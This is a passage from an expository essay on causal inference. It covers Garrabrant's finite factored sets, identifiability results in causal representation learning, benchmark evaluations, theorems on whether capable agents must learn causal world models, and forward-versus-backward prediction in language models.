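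Garrabrant gives an example in the comments on the forum version of his talk, *Finite Factored Sets* (2021). A coin toss decides whether someone rolls a six-sided or a ten-sided die, so an observer can see 16 outcomes. The model has one factor for the coin and one for each die, which gives 2 × 6 × 10 = 120 underlying worlds. Each world also specifies what the unrolled die would have shown. Some sets need hidden structure like this to be modelled with more than one factor. A set of seven observed worlds, for instance, has only the trivial factorisation with one factor, because seven is prime, but those worlds can still come from a larger set that has several factors.

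If any model fits the data, infinitely many do, because one can always add irrelevant hidden details. The method therefore infers that X is before Y only if X is before Y in every model that fits. The argument about the two digits meets this standard because it does not depend on X and Z themselves being factors.

### Does "before" mean earlier, or a cause?

The commenter cousin_it objected that "before" needn't match time or causation. Suppose ten envelopes contain independently chosen numbers. Bob opens all ten and then tells Alice what was in three of them. The history of Alice's knowledge is three envelopes and the history of Bob's is all ten, so Alice's knowledge counts as strictly before Bob's. But Bob knew first, and Alice knows only because he told her. The histories would be the same if Alice had opened three envelopes and told Bob about them before he opened the other seven.

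Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied that the answer changes if Alice could be wrong. If she mishears Bob in even one possible world, her belief depends on an extra factor that is not in the history of Bob's knowledge, so her belief is no longer before his knowledge. What Bob read in the three envelopes is then strictly before what Alice heard, which matches the causal direction. If Alice can't be wrong in any possible world, her belief can't be changed without changing the numbers in the envelopes.

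Garrabrant tentatively agreed and said this is partly why he calls the relation time rather than causality. He treats a variable as only the information it contains, so "what Alice knows" and "the contents of three envelopes" are the same variable if they always match. When cousin_it asked what a scientist could conclude from learning that X is before Y, he replied, "I don't have a great answer, which isn't a great sign." One of his partial answers was that anything orthogonal to Y is also orthogonal to X.

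The objection seems right about time, and Christiano's reply answers it about causation only if the set of possible worlds includes the ways messages can go wrong. Knowing that one variable is "before" another also doesn't determine what an intervention would do. In his AXRP interview, Garrabrant suggests thinking of an intervention as changing one factor and leaving the others alone. If X and Z are the printing machine's factors, changing Z changes Y but not X. "Set Y to 1" is ambiguous, however, because one could do it by changing either X or Z. The instruction to raise an average price is ambiguous in the same way.

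Cousin_it also asked why the starting state of a reversible process should provide the factors when its final state describes it equally well. Garrabrant answered with an example of two cells. At each step, the first stays the same and the second changes to show whether the two differed. If the cells start out independent, each 1 with probability 0.9, then after one step they have exactly the same probabilities as the printing machine. They are no longer independent, so the data favour taking the factors from the starting state, just as the independence of the flagpole's height and the sun's angle suggests that they are the causes.

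If each cell instead starts as a fair coin toss, the two cells remain independent at every step, and nothing distinguishes the first step from later ones. Cousin_it raised a related worry that almost everything looks uncorrelated in physical systems that have been mixing for a long time. Garrabrant replied that these apparent independences would only be approximate, but a learner with limited data might not be able to tell them from exact ones.

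### Later work and remaining limits

*Factored space models*, which Garrabrant wrote with five co-authors, restates the theory in more standard language. It calls orthogonality "structural independence" and the order "structural time". It also shows how to convert any causal graph with finitely many variables, each taking finitely many values, into a factored set. Each variable gets a separate factor for every combination of values its direct causes can take. If X → Y and both variables are 0 or 1, there is one factor for X, one for the value of Y if X is 0, and one for the value of Y if X is 1. One variable is then strictly before another exactly when a path of arrows leads from the first to the second. The reverse conversion isn't always possible, as the dice example shows.

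The theory has trouble with infinite sets. Take an endless sequence of independent binary digits, and consider whether they are all 0 and whether they are all 1. At least one of these events must have probability zero, so the answers are always independent, even though both depend on every digit. Some questions also have no history, because no smallest set of digits settles them. For example, you can find out whether the sequence contains finitely many 1s while ignoring the first thousand digits, or the first million. *A Theory of Structural Independence* (2024) uses measure theory, the general mathematics of probability, to develop a broader version that includes the finite theory as a special case.

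The method also relies on exact independence. If the printing machine's probabilities were 0.02, 0.08, 0.81 and 0.09, X and Z would both be 1 with probability 0.81, instead of the 0.801 that independence requires. The proof would no longer apply, but it would be hard to tell this difference from chance even after a few hundred observations. In AXRP's interview, Garrabrant says this kind of inference makes most sense for a trial one can repeat a huge number of times.

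Evenly balanced probabilities cause a different problem. If all four pairs of digits had probability 0.25, any two of X, Y and Z would be independent. Treating all three independences as orthogonality would prove both that X is strictly before Y and that Y is strictly before X. The contradiction would show that at least one independence was a coincidence, but not which one. Garrabrant says that standard causal graphs have a similar problem with special probabilities such as one half, and suggests adding symmetries to the framework to deal with it.

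Computation is a further obstacle. Four yes-or-no features give 16 possible worlds, and there are more than ten billion ways to partition them. Garrabrant left open whether any algorithm can always determine if one variable must come before another, because nobody knew a computable limit on the size of the hidden models that might be needed. An algorithm would also have to be fast to be practical.

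### Does the choice of variables still matter?

Suppose one learner describes the printing machine's output using X and Y, while another uses Z and Y. With a standard method, each learner finds that its two variables are correlated but can't infer a direction. With Garrabrant's method, both consider all 15 partitions of the same four worlds and conclude that X and Z are before Y. For a fixed set of worlds, the inferred order therefore doesn't depend on which variables a learner starts with.

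But someone still has to choose the set of possible worlds. A learner that can't tell 01 from 10 has only three worlds, with probabilities 0.01, 0.90 and 0.09. It can define Z but not X or Y, and no two of its non-constant variables are independent, so it can't infer an order. Missing records have a similar effect. If the printer jams whenever it should print 00 and leaves no record, X and Z are not independent in the remaining cases.

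Two learners with different sets of worlds may infer different amounts about order. But they can't infer opposite orders for the same two variables if they observe the same process without missing any cases and everything they conclude about orthogonality is true of the same underlying factors. The true model then fits both learners' data, so any order that either of them infers must be true of it, and two histories can't each lie strictly inside the other.

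This guarantee doesn't apply when one learner has seen only settled bathtubs and another has watched them drain, because the two have observed different situations. It also doesn't mean that a person and an AI can define the same variables. A system that learns from a camera can distinguish two worlds only if they produce different images, so the camera's position and resolution limit which variables the system can define.

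## Can learning methods recover causal variables and arrows from raw data?

Garrabrant's method considers every variable definable on a set of possible worlds, which is impractical for images with thousands of pixels. Causal representation learning methods try to learn both the causal variables and the arrows between them from raw data such as images. They narrow the choice of variables with assumptions about how the data arose.

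Researchers usually assume that a few hidden variables, V, produce each observation, X, through an unknown mixing function f, so that X = f(V). For example, the position and colour of a lamp might determine every pixel of a photograph. The learner receives only the photographs and has to find both a function that recovers the variables from the pixels and a causal graph that connects those variables.

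Theorists ask whether this problem is identifiable, meaning that the data and assumptions determine the answer uniquely, or up to a stated ambiguity. Some ambiguities are harmless, such as a learner being unable to tell from photographs whether people measure length in centimetres or inches, but others leave the arrows uncertain.

### Why more photographs don't help

Suppose each photograph shows a potted plant beside a gauge showing whether it got 1 or 2 litres of water. The plant's height is 10 cm per litre, plus 10 or 20 cm depending on its soil, and all four combinations of water and soil are equally common. Most people would describe the photographs with the graph water → height. But a learner could instead use water and the soil's contribution to height as its variables, with the contribution in centimetres calculated as height − 10 × litres. These two are independent, so its graph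 would have no arrows. Both descriptions reproduce the photographs with the right frequencies, so more photographs couldn't distinguish them.

Von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues (2023) point out in *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* that this alternative always exists, because any causal model can be rewritten in terms of the independent influences that feed into it. They call it a "spurious ICA solution", after independent component analysis, a technique for finding the independent sources behind mixed signals. If any smooth function could have mixed the signals, the learner can't even find the right independent sources, since many different sets would fit.

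### Perfect interventions

Now suppose someone cuts each plant to 10 or 20 cm, chosen at random. This is a perfect intervention on height, because it disconnects height from all its usual causes. In the new photographs, the learner's "soil" variable, height − 10 × litres, is 0 or 10 for plants that got 1 litre and −10 or 0 for plants that got 2, so it now depends on water. If the learner assumes that every intervention sets a single variable independently of the others, it has to reject the description without arrows.

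Cutting the plants also creates new combinations of values. Before the cutting, no plant that got 2 litres was only 20 cm tall, but afterwards some are. In *Interventional Causal Representation Learning*, Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues (2022) use such changes to recover hidden variables. They prove that perfect interventions can identify these variables up to relabelling and rescaling, while imperfect ones can leave each variable mixed with a few others.

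Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove a more general theorem, which allows any smooth causal relationships. For each hidden variable, the learner has two datasets in which someone intervened on that variable in different ways. The learner knows which datasets form a pair, but not which variable changed. The theorem assumes that:

- the learner knows how many hidden variables there are;
- the mixing function is smooth, invertible and the same in every dataset;
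- every intervention is perfect and sets only one variable;
- the ratio between the two probability densities for that variable always rises or always falls as its value increases;
- faithfulness holds.

The core of the proof is a comparison of how probable the same image is in the two datasets of a pair. Everything except the intervention is the same, so it cancels out and leaves

p′(v) / p″(v) = q′(z) / q″(z),

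where v is the true variable that someone set, p′ and p″ are its densities in the two datasets, and z, q′ and q″ are their counterparts in the learner's model. Since the left side always rises or always falls with v, one can work out v from z alone. Each learned variable therefore corresponds to one true variable. Faithfulness then ensures that the arrows match too.

Only the variables' labels and scales remain ambiguous, and a change of scale can be nonlinear, such as replacing height with its cube. Von Kügelgen and colleagues show that more interventional data could not remove this ambiguity. It doesn't affect the arrows or a measure of each arrow's strength, but it prevents the learner from predicting a plant's height in centimetres.

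This works only if the interventions are perfect. Fertiliser that adds 10 cm to every plant is a soft intervention, which changes how height is determined without disconnecting it from water. A learner that uses water and height as its variables can attribute the change to height, and one that uses water and soil can attribute it to soil, so the fertiliser doesn't help us choose between them.

### Several environments

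Perfect interventions on hidden variables are hard to arrange, so some theorems use naturally varying environments instead. Jin and Syrgkanis (2023), in *Learning Causal Representations from General Environments*, consider linear causal models with a linear mixing function. They require at least as many environments as variables. The environments must share the same graph and mixing function, but the causal effects must vary enough between them. The independent influences on the variables must have different distributions, at most one of which can be Gaussian (bell-shaped). Any number of variables may change between environments.

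Under these assumptions, the learner can recover every arrow, but not every variable. A variable may remain mixed with any direct cause that also directly affects everything the variable affects. In the plant example, height may remain mixed with water, because water directly affects height and height affects nothing else.

Suppose a litre of water adds 10 cm to a plant's height in one greenhouse and 15 cm in another. A learner might use height − 20 × litres in place of height. An extra litre lowers this variable by 10 in the first greenhouse and by 5 in the second, so the arrow from water remains. No fixed multiple of litres could cancel water's effect in both greenhouses. But extra water lowers the learner's variable and raises height, so the learner and a person can agree on every arrow and still mean different things by a variable. Jin and Syrgkanis prove that soft interventions can't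 remove this ambiguity in general, even if each changes only one variable.

One way to remove it is to include an environment where the causal effects vanish. If water had no effect on growth in some greenhouse, height would be independent of water there, but height − 20 × litres would still depend on it. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026), a review, describes a 2026 theorem that requires a reference condition of this kind. The theorem shows that the variables of a linear Gaussian model can be recovered up to relabelling and rescaling, even if the mixing function is nonlinear.

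Ng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing*, extend Jin and Syrgkanis's kind of result to nonlinear mixing and nonlinear causal effects. They assume that each variable is a function of its causes plus Gaussian noise. The logarithm of the probability density, plotted against a variable that affects no others, then bends by the same amount everywhere, which is usually not true for a variable that does affect others. The learner can therefore find a variable without effects, identify its causes, set it aside and repeat. The method needs many varied environments, at least 18 by their formula even for the graph Z1 → Z2 ← Z3.

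Their comparison with earlier theorems shows that some ambiguities do affect the arrows:

| What the variables may be mixed with | What the learner can recover of the graph |
|---|---|
| Nothing, apart from changes of label and scale | Every arrow |
| Direct causes that also affect everything the variable affects | Every arrow |
| Any direct or indirect causes | Which variables are upstream of which, but not which arrows are direct |
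| Certain causes, effects and other causes of those effects | Links without directions, including false links between causes of a shared effect |

*Beyond identifiability* (Lee, Jin and Aragam, 2026) reduces the number of datasets required. If each intervention fixes only one variable, the number of datasets has to grow in proportion to the number of variables. The paper allows interventions that fix several variables at once, without the learner knowing which. For every pair of variables, each must be fixed in some dataset where the other is not. Four datasets are enough for six variables, because each variable can be fixed in a different pair of datasets. Eight are enough for 70, because there are 70 ways to choose four datasets out of eight.

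The learner also needs ordinary data in which the noise in each variable changes by a different factor. Lee and colleagues then recover the graph, along with the variables up to label and scale. They also give guarantees for finite data. However, they assume that causal effects and mixing are both linear, which is rarely true of photographs.

### Time series and paired views

Other methods use the order in which observations arrive. *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (Gamella, Bing and Runge, 2025) describes the assumptions behind one of these, CITRIS. It assumes that each variable depends only on variables at the previous time step, not on others in the same step, and that the data include labels showing which variable, if any, someone intervened on at each step. Under these assumptions, a theorem guarantees that CITRIS recovers the part of each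 variable that interventions affect, up to an invertible transformation.

CITRIS assumes that every causal arrow runs from one time step to the next, so it doesn't have to infer which way the arrows point. This assumption is safe if the camera is fast compared with the process. But if the water level in a bathtub settles between frames, the tap and the water level will appear to change together, and the assumption fails.

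Methods can also learn from paired views. *Weakly supervised causal representation learning* (2022) uses observations from before and after an intervention, with all background influences unchanged. In the plant example, this would mean photographing the same plant before and after cutting it. The method can recover variables and arrows up to label and scale if each intervention is perfect and sets one variable, and every variable is sometimes the target. According to the paper, realistic sequences are unlikely to fit this before-and-after setup exactly.

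In a looser version, the views are different measurements of the same scene, such as an image and a light sensor's reading. Gamella and colleagues describe a theorem for this case, which requires each view to be a smooth, invertible function of some of the hidden variables. The learner can recover the block of variables that two views share, but only up to an invertible transformation of the whole block. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) describes such results as identifying "causal modules rather than individual scalar variables". They don't determine the arrows inside a module. For example, if a cause and its effect are both in the shared block, the learner could replace them with their sum and difference.

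### One "true" variable at a time

Many of these theorems assume that each intervention acts on exactly one hidden variable. *Linear Causal Representation Learning from Unknown Multi-node Interventions* (2024) notes that most existing work on interventions makes this assumption. Jin and Syrgkanis object that it is unclear how anyone could change just one variable before knowing what the variables are. *Identifiability Guarantees for Causal Disentanglement from Soft Interventions* (2023) relies on the assumption too, but acknowledges that having an intervention on every hidden variable already amounts to partial knowledge of them.

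In the plant example, suppose one laboratory can change the water and cut the plants, while another can change the water and repot the plants in randomly chosen soil. Both start with the same photographs and assume that each of their interventions is perfect and acts on one variable. The first laboratory will recover water → height, while the second will recover water and soil with no arrow between them, because repotting leaves height dependent on water but makes soil independent of everything else.

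Neither laboratory is wrong, since water and soil together determine height. But the "true" variables in these theorems are the ones that the available interventions set one at a time. Elementary actions determine the arrows in much the same way in Janzing and Garrido Mejia's account, and von Kügelgen and colleagues similarly describe causal variables as those on which interventions are defined. A robot and a person who can do different things to the same plants might therefore both meet the assumptions of the same theorem and end up with different graphs.

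Allowing interventions on several variables at once weakens the assumption but doesn't remove it. Lee and colleagues still need interventions that fix some hidden variables and leave the mechanisms behind the others unchanged, so it still matters which variables one counts as separate.

### An optical experiment

Gamella and colleagues tested three methods on a real system with known causes. The system was a "light tunnel", a chamber with red, green and blue lights at one end, two rotating polarising filters, a camera and several sensors. The five causal variables were the brightness of the three lights and the angles of the two filters. They chose how these variables affected one another, so the experiment mainly tested the assumptions about mixing. They also built a simulator that produced similar images without noise.

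A network trained with the correct answers could recover all five settings from the images, so the images contained the necessary information. The methods were not given those answers, and none consistently recovered the settings.

Gamella and colleagues gave 60,000 images to a contrastive method, which learns by telling apart datasets with different interventions. They scored it by pairing each true variable with a different learned variable so that the average correlation was as high as possible. This average, the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), was 0.89 on simulated images but only 0.29 on real ones. The graphs it learned from real images varied greatly between runs and were on average 7.6 arrow changes from the correct graph, although five variables form only ten pairs. The researchers attribute the failure to noise in the real images, because the method's theory assumes that the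 same settings always produce the same image.

The other two methods performed about the same on simulated images as on real ones. The method that used several views recovered the colours of the lights from images and light sensors, but it couldn't recover a filter's angle from images and a sensor that measured that angle almost perfectly. With CITRIS, the learned variables assigned to each setting explained on average 9 percent of that setting's variation in the real data and 12 percent in the simulated data.

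The theorems typically assume unlimited data and perfect training, so these results don't refute them. Gamella and colleagues reproduced the methods' original synthetic results and searched for better training settings, but couldn't rule out training problems for the last two methods. Their experiment still shows that a proof of identifiability is weak evidence that a trained model has found the right variables, even in a simple system.

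### Why two scores can disagree

*CausalVerse* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tests methods on more complicated scenes, using computer-generated images and videos whose causal variables are known. Among the methods tested on images of a ball on a slope, a cylinder compressing a spring, and light refracting, a contrastive method averaged 0.97 on R² but only 0.43 on MCC.

R² measures how much of the variation in the true variables can be predicted from all the learned variables together. A score of 0.97 means almost no information is missing. MCC is high only if each true variable closely tracks a single learned one. Suppose two independent quantities have the same spread, and a system represents them by their sum and difference. The sum and difference determine both quantities exactly, so R² is 1. But each has a correlation of only about 0.71 with either quantity, so MCC is about 0.71.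 If a system blends four quantities equally, MCC can fall to 0.5 with no loss of information.

The contrastive method had therefore kept the information but not separated it into the variables the scene's designers used. Its theory guarantees no more than this, since the method was designed to recover blocks. A method designed to recover individual variables did better on MCC but averaged only 0.58. Its theory requires more environments than the four views available, and its score improved when Chen and colleagues generated enough environments. On the two video scenes they tested, no method scored above about 0.25. The gap between the scores matters for finding causal arrows because sums and differences of variables can hide the independences that distinguish causes from effects.

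The scores themselves can also mislead. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, tested them on artificial representations whose quality they knew in advance, and found that every common score fails in at least one ordinary setting:

- MCC approaches 1 for thoroughly mixed variables if the true variables are strongly correlated, as causes and effects often are.
- MCC reached 0.83 for random noise when there were half as many learned variables as samples.
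- R² gave no false credit for noise, but can't distinguish mixed variables from separate ones.
- DCI-D, which measures whether each learned variable helps to predict only one true variable, was perfect for a representation that had lost nine of ten variables.

MCC can also understate what a system has learned, for instance when the system spreads one quantity over several variables. The contrastive method's score of 0.43 on *CausalVerse* is therefore good evidence that its learned variables don't match the designers' one for one, but it doesn't show that the learned variables are useless for causal reasoning.

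Joshi and colleagues add that a scene may have no single correct list of variables. Their example is a circuit described by temperature, resistance, current and voltage. Resistance depends on temperature, and voltage is current times resistance, so only two of the four can vary freely. A system that represents only temperature and current therefore loses no information. They argue that the right level of detail depends on the task.

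### Defining a causal world model

Kori and Russo (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*, propose judging a world model by whether it preserves what someone needs it for. Their example is a robot that sees images of a red block and a blue block, and has to push the red one to a goal. They divide its causal world model into parts that:

- infer objects, their properties and their relations from an image;
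- predict how these will change, with or without a given action;
- turn the predicted state back into an image;
- describe which actions the robot tends to take;
- score actions and states by how well they serve the robot's goal.

Kori and Russo state what may differ in each part of a model without changing anything important. For example, two models might store the blocks in opposite slots, which is harmless if their actions and goals are swapped to match. The causal graph has less room to differ, because two graphs that fit the same observations can predict different effects for the same action.

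Predicting what follows a recorded action isn't enough either, because the person acting may have responded to something the camera can't show, such as a tilted table. Kori and Russo therefore interpret such predictions causally only if the actions were random, or if the model's state includes everything that influenced both the action and its outcome. The recordings must also include every relevant action in every relevant state.

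If these conditions hold, two models can support the same decisions without being identical. A single translation between their states must also match up their actions, what those actions affect, the predicted results and the goals. The best plan in one model then corresponds to the best plan in the other.

This is a more useful standard for comparing an AI with a person than demanding identical variables, because it allows different internal descriptions but still requires agreement about the effects of actions. It is also hard to apply, because someone would first have to find the translation between the person's description and the AI's, and Kori and Russo provide no learning algorithm or experiments.

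## Must a capable agent learn the true causal order?

Researchers in causal representation learning study what a learner can recover from data, while other theorists ask what an agent must have learned if it acts well in enough situations. If every such agent had to learn the true causal graph, a capable AI would agree with any person who had also got the graph right.

### Acting well when the environment changes

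In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider an agent that observes part of its environment, makes a decision and receives a utility, a number that measures how good the outcome is. The decision affects the utility but not the rest of the environment, as when a program predicts whether a storeroom is damp. Regret is the expected utility an agent loses by not making the best possible decision. The program might score 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. If it is right 85 percent of the time when it could have been right 90 percent, its regret is 0.05.

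The environment then changes through "local interventions". Each changes a variable by a rule that does not depend on any other variable, such as fixing its value or adding a constant to it. Richens and Everitt chose these because describing them does not require knowing which way the causal arrows point, and they also allow mixtures, which apply one of several interventions at random. The agent knows which change has happened but cannot practise in the new environment before deciding.

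Their main theorem concerns an agent with zero regret after every mixture of local interventions. It assumes that no single decision is best in all circumstances. In almost all environments, the agent's decisions are then enough to work out every arrow and probability among the variables that directly or indirectly affect the utility. The converse also holds, since anyone with the full causal model can work out the best decision after each intervention.

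In one of their examples, a doctor moves to a ward where all the patients have received a certain treatment. To keep making good decisions without experimenting, the doctor must know how the treatment affects diseases and how those diseases cause symptoms. An Alignment Forum post, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, gives the intuition that to control the utility, an agent needs to know how the utility's direct causes affect it, then what affects those causes, and so on backwards.

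### How choices reveal probabilities

The storeroom example shows how the proof works. Suppose the room is damp with probability 0.3 when the window is shut and 0.9 when it is open, probabilities taken from a worked example by Ceriscioli and Mohan in *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*. An observer knows how the program scores points but sees only its predictions.

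The observer tells the program that someone has either shut the window, with probability q, or soaked the room, with probability 1 − q. The room is then damp with probability 0.3q + (1 − q) = 1 − 0.7q. A program with no regret predicts "damp" when this probability is above one half and "dry" when it is below, so it switches its prediction at q = 5/7. The observer can use that switch point to find p, the unknown probability of damp with the window shut, by solving p × 5/7 + 2/7 = 1/2, which gives p = 0.3.

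For the open window, the observer mixes opening it with drying out the room. The program now switches at q = 5/9, which gives a probability of 0.9. The difference from the earlier 0.3 shows that the window affects the damp. If people merely opened the window whenever they noticed damp, forcing it open or shut would not change the damp, and both calculations would give the same probability.

If the program's regret can be as high as 0.05, it might switch anywhere between q = 0.68 and q = 0.75, and the observer's estimate of 0.3 could instead be anywhere from 0.26 to 0.33. If the regret can reach 0.10, the range is 0.22 to 0.36. Richens and Everitt prove that the error grows in proportion to regret when regret is small. If opening the window raised the probability of damp only from 0.30 to 0.33, an observer could not distinguish this effect from the program's mistakes. Their procedure omits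 such weak arrows but never adds false ones. They also used it to recover causal models in simulations of 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden variables.

The theorem shows that someone could calculate a causal model from the agent's decisions. It doesn't show that the agent stores or consults a causal graph, although the paper's title suggests it does. It also doesn't predict that training will produce an agent whose decisions allow this calculation. A program trained only on how often open windows and damp occur together can't determine which causes the other without further assumptions. The theorem implies that this program will fail after some changes, however much data of the same kind it receives.

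### Many goals in one environment

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) keep the environment the same and vary the goal. Their agent sees the full state of the environment at every step and can get from any state to any other. The probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and the agent's action. A transition model is a list of these probabilities.

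A goal can require a sequence of up to n sub-goals, and can offer alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either complete a series of repairs or find an engineer and report the fault. The agent's failure rate, δ, limits how far it falls short of the best possible agent. If the best agent would achieve a goal with probability 0.8 and δ is 0.1, this agent must achieve it with probability at least 0.72.

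The theorem states that one can calculate every transition probability P from the agent's choices, with an error of at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11 when n is 51 and about 0.01 when n is 5,001. So even an agent that often fails must have learned an accurate model if it can pursue long enough sequences.

The proof again uses the point where an agent's choice switches. Suppose pushing a lever opens a door 60 percent of the time. An agent can succeed by getting either at most r openings from 100 pushes or more than r, but its first action must commit it to one of these. A good agent bets on "more than r" when r is 40 and on "at most r" when r is 80. It switches near 60, so the switching point gives an estimate of the probability that a push opens the door.

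The guarantee doesn't cover agents that pursue only immediate results. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can perform perfectly on one-step goals even though its choices give no information about the transition probabilities. In their experiments on random environments with 20 states and 5 actions, every agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption. The procedure still recovered the transition model with a low average error.

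### Why a transition model fixes fewer arrows

Suppose pressing a button usually leaves two lights either both on or both off. An agent that knows how often each combination occurs can plan for any goal involving the lights. But these frequencies don't show whether one light affects the other, or in which direction. Knowing this would matter only if someone switched one light on directly.

An agent's transition model covers the effects of its own actions, but not the effects of every change that someone else might make. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals. They leave open exactly how much causal knowledge their agent must have.

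The missing arrows are the ones between variables at the same time step. Which arrows are missing depends on how long a step is, as with a bathtub that settles between observations.

### Agents that affect their surroundings

Richens and Everitt's theorem doesn't cover agents that change the environment they are trying to control, as most real agents do. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) remove this restriction in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*. One of their examples is an AI that controls a sprinkler. It gains utility when the grass is wet but loses some for using water, and rain can also wet the grass. They prove that an agent that adapts to changes in such an environment must also have learned the environment's causal model.

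According to the workshop version of their work, an observer who wants to extract that model must already know all the variables, the utility function, and the agent's best decisions after every mixture of local interventions. The observer must also know which variables the decision directly affects, what else affects those variables, and the probabilities involved. In the sprinkler example, the observer would already have to know how the sprinkler and the rain affect the grass. The procedure recovers the rest of the graph, but the observer has to know the immediate effects of the agent's own action beforehand.

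For tasks with many steps, Ceriscioli and Mohan apply the procedure to two consecutive steps and can recover arrows both within a step and between steps. This works if the environment follows the same rules throughout. Their counterexample is a farm where rain saturates the soil for part of the year. Anyone who applied the procedure to two days in the rainy season would conclude that irrigation doesn't affect soil moisture.

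In all these theorems, the agent knows its goal or which change has happened. Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, study an agent that has to work out from experience which environment it is in. Suppose two buildings have identical junctions, but the exit is to the left in one and to the right in the other. An agent that does well in both must have something in its memory at the junction that differs between the buildings. If a wrong turn costs 1 point and the agent averages within 0.05 points of the best possible score in each building, it can take the wrong turn at most 5 percent of the time. Its memories in the two buildings must then differ by at least 0.9, on a scale where 0 means they have the same distribution and 1 means they never overlap. (This assumes that the agent always reaches the junction and that later rewards count fully.)

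This theorem doesn't require the agent to distinguish environments in which the same actions are best, even if X causes Y in one and Y causes X in the other. Yamin and colleagues prove a further theorem for memories that also allow accurate predictions of how well each action would serve certain test goals. One can decode approximate transition probabilities from such a memory, but these still leave some causal arrows undetermined.

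### Agreement relative to variables and actions

Two agents with zero regret after every mixture of local interventions on the same variables must agree on the causal arrows that matter to both their utilities, because the proof recovers the same true graph from each. If their regret is small but not zero, they must still agree on the strong arrows. This holds regardless of how the agents were built or trained.

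But the theorist chooses the variables, and that choice determines which interventions are local. Suppose one agent describes the world by X and Y, and another by their sum and difference. Setting the sum to 10 while keeping the difference fixed changes X by an amount that depends on Y, so the intervention is local only for the second agent. Richens and Everitt point out that some set of variables always includes all the common causes, but that set need not be unique. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026), which describes how an agent can plan when it doesn't know what has changed, also starts from a state already divided into variables. A learner that had to find the variables in raw images would also face identifiability problems.

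Two perfectly competent agents can even draw opposite causal arrows between the same two variables. Suppose two AIs replaced the officials who could each change prices and wages in only one region. Each AI could have zero regret across the interventions available to it, yet their choices would imply opposite arrows between average prices and average wages.

More often, agents that are competent at different actions would have gaps in their causal knowledge. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that copes with fewer changes to learn only part of the causal graph. If two agents both cope well with a change, neither can be badly wrong about how it affects their best decisions. If only one copes well, the other might have a false belief about the change's effects or none at all. It would help to show that agents with the same physical constraints share a causal perspective, but the theorems don't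 show this.

An agent's goal also limits what it must learn. A program that predicts damp must learn what makes a room damp, but the theorem doesn't require it to learn whether damp causes mould. The agent can even miss some causes of the utility itself. In one exception Richens and Everitt describe, a variable changes the spread of the utility but not its average, so it never affects the best decision. People who care about mould or risk may therefore need causal links that a highly competent agent hasn't learned.

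### Reading causal order from behaviour

An observer rarely sees how an AI would respond to every possible change. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask what an observer can infer from the AI's behaviour in a familiar environment. They assume that the AI bases its choices on some internal causal model and correctly predicts the results of its decisions in that environment.

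The paper's main example is a medical AI that chooses between drugs A and B. Forty percent of patients have good blood pressure, and of these, half do well on A and all do well on B. Of the other patients, a third do well on either drug. Overall, 40 percent do well on A and 60 percent on B, so the AI prescribes B. If every patient also takes a medicine that makes their blood pressure good, the earlier results don't show how the 60 percent whose blood pressure used to be poor will respond to either drug. Between 20 and 80 percent of all patients could do well on A, and between 40 and 100 percent on B.

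At least three causal models fit everything the observer has seen:

| What the AI might believe | Do well on A after the change | Do well on B after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Better blood pressure makes B work for more patients and A for fewer | 20% | 80% |
| Better blood pressure makes A work for more patients and B for fewer | 80% | 40% |
| Health affects blood pressure, but not the reverse | 40% | 60% |

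Bellot and colleagues construct the first two models to show that the observer can't predict which drug the AI will choose. The third model also fits the AI's ordinary behaviour if some patients who recover on either drug have good blood pressure only because they are well. Its arrow between health and blood pressure runs the other way, so the observer can't infer the AI's causal direction from that behaviour. Watching the AI choose B after the change wouldn't let the observer infer the direction either, because B is better in both the first and third models.

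Sometimes the observer can rule out a choice. If 90 percent of patients already had good blood pressure and responded in the same way, between 45 and 55 percent would do well on A after the change, and at least 90 percent would do well on B, so the AI would have to choose B. Bellot and colleagues show that results from several environments narrow the possibilities further, as does knowing part of the causal structure. But if the AI learns only that something about blood pressure will change, but not what, the observer cannot rule out any choice from the AI's past behaviour.

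These bounds are compatible with Richens and Everitt's theorem because the theorem uses decisions from a huge range of changed environments. Learning an AI's causal order from outside would therefore require testing how it responds to many interventions, including mixtures. Richens and colleagues add that their procedure can recover an agent's beliefs, even false ones, if the agent acts nearly optimally according to its own model, but the result would still be a transition model.

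The observer also has to know what the agent is trying to achieve. Suppose the storeroom program gives extra weight to detecting damp when the window is open. Its switching point would depend on the window even if the program had learned that windows don't affect damp. An observer who assumed the program weighted all correct predictions equally would infer an arrow from window to damp that is not in the program's model.

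## Do language models draw the arrows people draw?

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Researchers can ask it in plain words what causes what, so they don't have to infer its causal beliefs from its choices alone. If its weights are public, they can also look for those beliefs in its internal activity. Most language models read from left to right, which might give them a causal direction.

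### Predicting text backwards

In *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models*, Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler (2024) trained pairs of models on the same text with the same settings, one to predict the next token and the other to predict the previous one. They compared the models' losses, which are lower when a model gives the correct tokens higher probabilities.

| Language | Forward loss | Backward loss | Difference |
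|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2.88 | 2.902 | 0.76% |
| French | 2.788 | 2.862 | 2.65% |

A loss of 2.88 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 17.8 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 2.902 corresponds to 18.2 tokens. The gap is small, but it favoured forward prediction in all eleven languages tested. It grew as the context lengthened from 16 to 512 tokens, and it was generally larger for bigger models.

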